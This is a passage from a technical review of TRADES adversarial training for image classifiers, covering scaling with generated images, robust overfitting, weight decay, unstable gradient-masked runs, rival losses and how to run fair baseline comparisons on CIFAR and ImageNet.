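The result in the last row comes more from longer training than from the number of images. At 400 epochs, Wang and colleagues gained only 1.2 points by going from 1 million to 50 million images. With 20 million images, they gained 3.6 points by training for 2,400 epochs instead of 400. A larger set of images helps mainly by allowing longer training without overfitting.

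Network size matters less. With a million images and the same training schedule, Wang and colleagues got 63.35% from WideResNet-28-10 and 65.54% from WideResNet-70-16, which has more than seven times as many parameters. Their best large network, trained on 50 million images, reached 70.69%. Peng and colleagues raised this to 71.07% by using the same recipe with a redesigned network, which had a different balance of depth and width and smoother activation functions, among other changes. The same kind of redesign had added 3.5 points to the smaller network with a million images, so the benefits of better design and more data overlap.

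Generated images also weaken the effect of β. In Wang and colleagues' tests with a million images, raising β from 2 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 1.0 point and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points. Raising it further to 8 slightly lowered both. In 2019, raising β from 1 to 6 had increased robust accuracy by more than seven points.

The models that set these records were trained with TRADES, but the improvements came mostly from added images and longer training. Rebuffi and colleagues used TRADES in every experiment, so we can't tell from their results whether PGD adversarial training would have gained as much from the same images.

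### The record and the remaining gap

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, hold the CIFAR-10 record of 73.71% robust accuracy, with 93.68% clean accuracy. They also used TRADES, with β = 5, to train a WideResNet-94-16 on 300 million different generated images, repeating some for a total of 500 million samples.

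To decide how to spend their computing budget, they trained networks of eight sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a formula:

loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and images. B and E depend on the quality of the generated images. The fit suggested that the 70.69% network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of training it had received. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% with the same amount of computation.

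The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Getting close to that by scale alone would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Part of this computation goes to the attack inside the training loop. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a TRADES step with ten PGD steps takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step.

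To find out why the limit is below 100%, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. On average, they classified about 64% correctly. Assuming that people would get all the other images right, human accuracy would be 90.46%. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognizable or made it look like something else. Without those images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

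The human estimate closely matches the predicted limit, which is suggestive, but it comes from only three raters, all from the research team. The attacks also targeted the network rather than the raters, so 90.46% does not measure how people would do against attacks designed for them. The invalid images are a more solid finding because they show that changes within the 8/255 limit can alter what an image depicts. Perfect accuracy on this test is therefore the wrong goal, although the network still has a lot of room to improve on the valid images.

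### Clean accuracy and harder datasets

Bunzel compared the networks on RobustBench with undefended networks of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10, the defended networks' clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower on average. Many comparisons used a similar architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one, but the 41 exact matches had a similar average gap of 7.9 points.

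An undefended WideResNet-28-10 has 96.0% clean accuracy in this comparison. The released TRADES model, which uses a slightly larger network, is about 11 points lower. Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10, trained with 20 million generated images, is only 3.6 points lower. The smaller gap may be partly due to the extra images rather than a defense that reduces clean accuracy less, because the undefended network did not train on those images.

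The drop is larger on CIFAR-100, at 14.0 points for exact matches. TRADES is just as prominent among the top entries there. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16, trained with TRADES at β = 5, led RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list with 42.66% robust accuracy. The same network with MeanSparse added was second. A network trained with the decoupled divergence loss was fourth with 39.18%, while the same architecture trained with the ordinary TRADES loss reached 38.77%.

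ImageNet has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, and RobustBench uses a smaller perturbation limit for it, 4/255. Bunzel found an average drop of 8.5 points on ImageNet. Peng and colleagues used TRADES on both CIFAR datasets, but trained their ImageNet networks with PGD adversarial training and a faster variant of it. Their best ImageNet network had 48.94% robust accuracy, well below the leading entry. One team's choice is weak evidence about the other ImageNet entries, but it means one cannot assume that the success of TRADES on CIFAR carries over to ImageNet.

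## TRADES as a retrained baseline: early stopping, tuning and unstable runs

Researchers who propose a new training method often train their own TRADES network for comparison, so that both methods use the same architecture and data. That network's score depends on how long they train it and on several settings unrelated to the TRADES loss. The 2019 results, in which TRADES beat PGD adversarial training by 9.6 points under a PGD attack, also depend on these choices.

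### Early stopping

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that adversarial training reduces robustness if it goes on too long. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, tenfold after epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy peaked shortly after the first cut and then fell. They called this robust overfitting and also found it on CIFAR-100, SVHN (a set of house-number photographs) and ImageNet, where robust accuracy fell by 22.8 points.

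The remedy is early stopping, which means using the version of the network from its best epoch instead of its last one. Penalizing large weights, masking parts of the training images and blending pairs of images all helped less.

TRADES overfits too. The public TRADES code stops after 76 epochs, one epoch after its first learning-rate cut, but Rice and colleagues ran it for the full 200. These are the robust accuracies under their version of PGD:

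| Training method (CIFAR-10) | Best epoch | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 55.0% | 49.4% |

The two methods are less than two points apart within each column, a much smaller difference than the gap between the columns. Mądry and colleagues had trained their PGD network for 200 epochs without early stopping, so the 2019 comparison was between a TRADES network near its best epoch and a PGD network that had probably trained past its best epoch.

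Picking the best epoch by its accuracy on the test images can inflate the reported accuracy, because the same images are used to choose and evaluate the network. The effect seems small. When Rice and colleagues chose the epoch with 1,000 held-out training images instead, a ResNet-18 scored 53.1%, compared with 53.3% when they used the test images.

The early-stopped PGD network from "Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning" has 53.42% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly more than the released TRADES model's 53.08%. But the PGD network is a WideResNet-34-20, twice as wide as the TRADES model and with about four times as many parameters. In a later study of PGD adversarial training, that extra width raised robust accuracy by about one point. TRADES would probably have been slightly ahead if both networks had been the same size.

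### Weight decay

In the later study, *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020), Pang, Yang and colleagues were puzzled that early stopping could let PGD training catch up with TRADES when TRADES had also stopped early. So they compared the training settings of about twenty papers and found them highly inconsistent, even where the architectures matched.

Weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update, was the setting that mattered most. Zhang and colleagues had used 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005. In Pang and colleagues' experiments with PGD adversarial training on WideResNet-34-10, the larger value raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.72% to 52.19%. Clean accuracy barely changed (86.14% to 86.07%), so someone checking only clean accuracy would not notice that a baseline was badly tuned.

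TRADES gained from the same change. At its original limit of 0.031, the retrained WideResNet-34-10 rose from 51.85% to 54.64%. The first figure is 1.2 points below the released model's, although the retraining was meant to use the original settings. Someone who reruns the published TRADES recipe may therefore get a weaker baseline than the network Zhang and colleagues released.

With perturbations limited to 8/255, the retrained TRADES averaged 53.94% accuracy under AutoAttack over five runs. A single WideResNet-34-20 reached 54.39% with no change to the loss, the highest AutoAttack result at the time for a network trained without extra data.

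### The loss under equal settings

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained more than 150 networks to separate the effects of the loss, the data, the network and other choices. Like Pang and colleagues, they trained networks with TRADES and with PGD adversarial training, using matching settings and early stopping. The table combines the two groups' CIFAR-10 results. Gowal and colleagues measured robust accuracy with parts of AutoAttack plus the MultiTargeted attack, a combination that gives nearly the same figures as AutoAttack.

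| Study and network | PGD training, clean | PGD training, robust | TRADES, clean | TRADES, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang, ResNet-18 | 82.52% | 48.51% | 80.23% | 48.96% |
| Pang, WideResNet-34-10 | 86.07% | 52.19% | 84.04% | 53.83% |
| Pang, WideResNet-34-20 | 86.97% | 53.26% | 85.87% | 54.22% |
| Gowal, WideResNet-28-10 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 82.74% | 51.91% |
| Gowal, WideResNet-28-10, extra images | 90.93% | 58.41% | 88.36% | 59.45% |

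TRADES has higher robust accuracy in every row, by 0.5 to 1.6 points, and lower clean accuracy, by 1.1 to 2.6 points. The robust gains are unlikely to be due to chance, since ten repeats of PGD training in Gowal and colleagues' basic setting had a standard deviation of only 0.23 points. The gap varies with the training recipe, and Peng and colleagues found a lead of 3.3 points on one network and none on another. Even so, most of the nine-point lead between the released models under AutoAttack came from something other than the loss.

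In the same study, MART, the TRADES variant that gives more weight to misclassified images, reached 51.93% without extra images, level with TRADES. With extra images it reached 58.25%, slightly less than PGD training.

Gowal and colleagues presented their result as a correction to Rice and colleagues, who had concluded that early-stopped PGD training was as good as the newer methods. Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of attack. On Pang and colleagues' WideResNet-34-20, PGD training is 0.2 points ahead under ten-step PGD (57.57% against 57.40%), but TRADES is one point ahead under AutoAttack. Rice and colleagues compared the methods under PGD, where this advantage doesn't appear.

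TRADES differs from PGD training both in its loss and in what its training attack maximizes. Gowal and colleagues tried the four combinations on CIFAR-10 without extra images:

| Loss for the weights | Attack maximizes cross-entropy | Attack maximizes the divergence |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 50.80% | 48.53% |
| TRADES | 52.76% | 51.91% |

The benefit comes from the loss used to train the weights. Using the divergence to search for adversarial examples slightly hurts here, but with extra images the original TRADES combination of that loss and search did best, at 59.45% against 58.98%.

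Simpler changes to PGD training can give a similar gain. When Gowal and colleagues raised the perturbation limit in training from 8/255 to 9.6/255 but still tested at 8/255, robust accuracy rose to 51.81%, almost the same as TRADES, and clean accuracy was 0.9 points higher. When they trained with extra images, the larger limit closed only about a third of the gap between PGD training and TRADES. Keeping a running average of the weights and testing with that average added 1.4 points to the robust accuracy of ordinary PGD training, slightly more than switching to TRADES did.

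On this evidence the TRADES loss is a real but modest improvement, about as large as several other training choices.

### Runs that look robust but are not

All these comparisons assume that a training recipe gives about the same network each time. Li and colleagues questioned this in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024). They trained ResNet-18 with different random seeds, mainly on CIFAR-100, and compared ten-step PGD with AutoAttack.

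| CIFAR-100 run | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 24.41% | 20.27% | 4.14 points |
| Unstable | 28.72% | 10.42% | 18.30 points |

The unstable network scores more than four points higher than the other under PGD, but under AutoAttack it is only about half as robust. In the unstable runs, a black-box attack also reduced accuracy more than PGD did. This is a standard warning sign of gradient masking, which Li and colleagues identify as the cause.

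The TRADES loss allows this because training searches for the worst image with only ten gradient steps. A network can lower the robustness term by making its loss surface so bumpy that those steps end at a harmless image even though damaging ones remain nearby. Adversarial logit pairing, an earlier method that TRADES resembles, looked robust at first but failed against stronger attacks.

To detect the problem during training, Li and colleagues use a quantity called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which measures how far the attack is from having converged:

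FOSC = ε × ‖g‖₁ − ⟨x′ − x, g⟩

Here g is the gradient of the attacker's loss at the attacked image x′, ‖g‖₁ is the sum of its absolute values, and the last term is the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient. Take an image with two pixels, ε = 0.03 and g = (2, −1). If the attack has moved the pixels by (0.03, −0.03), it has gone as far as it can in the direction of the gradient, and FOSC is 0.09 − 0.09 = 0. If it has moved them by (−0.03, −0.03), FOSC is 0.09 + 0.03 = 0.12, so the gradient still points towards an image with a higher loss that the attack has not reached.

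Some unstable runs recovered on their own, which led Li and colleagues to suggest adding Gaussian noise to the training inputs whenever FOSC passes a threshold. They also suggested changing the settings or training again.

A similar failure is well known in fast adversarial training, which uses a single attack step to save computation. Accuracy under PGD can collapse to nearly 0% within a few epochs while accuracy under the one-step attack rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, attribute this to training on attacks of a fixed size, because the network learns to resist changes of exactly that size and remains weak against others. They prevent it by varying the step size, which makes the training attack less predictable, as Li and colleagues' noise does. Their own early-warning measure is the similarity between the gradient's directions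 before and after the attack step. In one run it began to fall about 50 batches before the one-step and PGD accuracies visibly separated, and earlier than the TRADES divergence did. It is not known whether this measure would also work for TRADES, which uses ten attack steps.

### How far the instability undermines TRADES

Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should not fully trust plain TRADES as a baseline. How well that holds depends strongly on β and on the dataset:

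| Dataset | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, batch size 256 | 10 of 10 unstable | 7 of 10 unstable | 0 of 10 unstable |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 of 6 unstable | none unstable | none unstable |

Smaller batches and larger learning rates also made instability more likely.

The warning is fully justified for CIFAR-100 at β = 1, where every run failed. Zhang and colleagues recommend values of β from 1 to 10, and a researcher plotting clean against robust accuracy has to include low values. A curve based on PGD could be badly wrong at low β.

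The study's ten runs at β = 6, the value Zhang and colleagues used for the released model, were all stable. That doesn't prove the setting is safe, since one that failed a quarter of the time would still give ten stable runs about 6% of the time. Pang and colleagues provide more evidence that training is stable on CIFAR-10. They trained TRADES five times at each of two perturbation limits, changing only the weight decay from the original recipe, and the AutoAttack results had standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.24 points. A single collapse like the one on CIFAR-100 would have made the spread far larger.

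The main experiments also kept the learning rate constant throughout training, whereas TRADES and most other recipes reduce it. In a smaller set of runs with a decaying learning rate, all three at β = 1 were still unstable, but all three at β = 3 and all three at β = 6 were stable. If the failure rate at β = 3 had stayed at 70%, the chance of three stable runs would have been only about 3%. Decay therefore probably helps at β = 3, but it clearly does not prevent instability at β = 1.

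Nobody appears to have published a replication of the study or a reply to it. Recent record-setting networks used β = 5, which falls between two of the tested values. Those networks were much larger and were trained on generated images, so the ResNet-18 results provide little evidence about them. Their leaderboard scores come from AutoAttack in any case.

Masking is not unique to TRADES. Gowal and colleagues trained networks with attacks on the margin between class scores, then tested them with a 40-step PGD attack and a stronger set of attacks. Accuracy was 5.9 points lower under the stronger set for PGD training, but only 3.2 points lower for TRADES. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that networks trained on completely random labels converged with TRADES, while PGD training could fail to converge because of unstable gradients. Random labels are far from normal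 use, and the two methods behave similarly on true labels, but the result is a reason not to treat TRADES as the less stable method in general.

An unstable TRADES run can make the baseline look too strong when a paper reports only PGD, so a better method may appear to lose. Under AutoAttack, the same network makes TRADES look far too weak, and almost any new method appears to win. Early stopping can make this worse, because researchers usually keep the epoch with the highest PGD accuracy, and in an unstable run the gradients may well be masked at that epoch.

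### A rival loss, ADV-COMP-SUM

Mao, Mohri and Zhong introduced a loss called ADV-COMP-SUM in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) and reported that it beats TRADES. It replaces cross-entropy with a more general function of p, the probability of the true class:

(p^(τ−1) − 1) / (1 − τ)

As τ approaches 1, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, −ln p. The experiments used τ = 0.4, which penalizes low probabilities more heavily. At p = 0.8 the loss is 0.24, compared with 0.22 for cross-entropy, but at p = 0.1 it is 4.97, compared with 2.30. The full loss adds a smoothness term that discourages the class scores from changing under attack, so its structure resembles that of TRADES.

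Mao and colleagues took care with the comparison by reproducing the TRADES results of Gowal and colleagues, running each method three times and evaluating with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, their loss beat TRADES by at least 0.6 points in robust accuracy for every network, and its clean accuracy was also higher. Changing β normally raises one accuracy and lowers the other, so a poorly chosen β is unlikely to explain a gain in both. The lead in robust accuracy was 1.12 points on CIFAR-100 with WideResNet-70-16 and 0.29 points on SVHN with WideResNet-34-20.

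On CIFAR-10, the smallest lead under a 40-step PGD attack was 1.36 points, more than twice the smallest lead under AutoAttack. Part of the apparent advantage under PGD may therefore come from resistance to PGD specifically, as with MART.

Zhong's doctoral thesis, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), still uses the same comparison as evidence, with networks from WideResNet-28-10 upwards and results for both PGD and AutoAttack. The largest network, WideResNet-70-16, has 57.77% robust accuracy with the new loss, compared with the 57.20% that Gowal and colleagues reported for TRADES on that architecture. Both figures are for training without extra images, so they don't show whether the advantage would remain after training on millions of generated images.

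### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison trains TRADES and the new method with the same network, data, number of epochs and weight decay, and tunes each a comparable amount. Copying a TRADES score from an older paper or running the 2019 settings unchanged can understate its accuracy by one or two points, which is more than the reported gain from many new losses. A PGD baseline needs comparable tuning, including a trial of a slightly larger perturbation limit in training.

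Researchers should choose the stopping epoch on held-out images, preferably with a stronger attack than 20-step PGD, and then run AutoAttack on the chosen network. They should report β and clean accuracy next to robust accuracy. If the methods differ in clean accuracy, varying β to compare them at equal clean accuracy is more informative, provided that AutoAttack confirms the robust accuracy of the runs at low β.

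With a standard deviation of 0.23 points across repeated runs and three runs per method, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.19 points, so a lead of 0.2 could easily be chance, while one of 0.6 probably is not. An average can hide a collapsed run, so papers should report PGD and AutoAttack results for each seed. If a network's two results differ by much more than the usual three to five points, that is a reason to inspect it before using it in a comparison.
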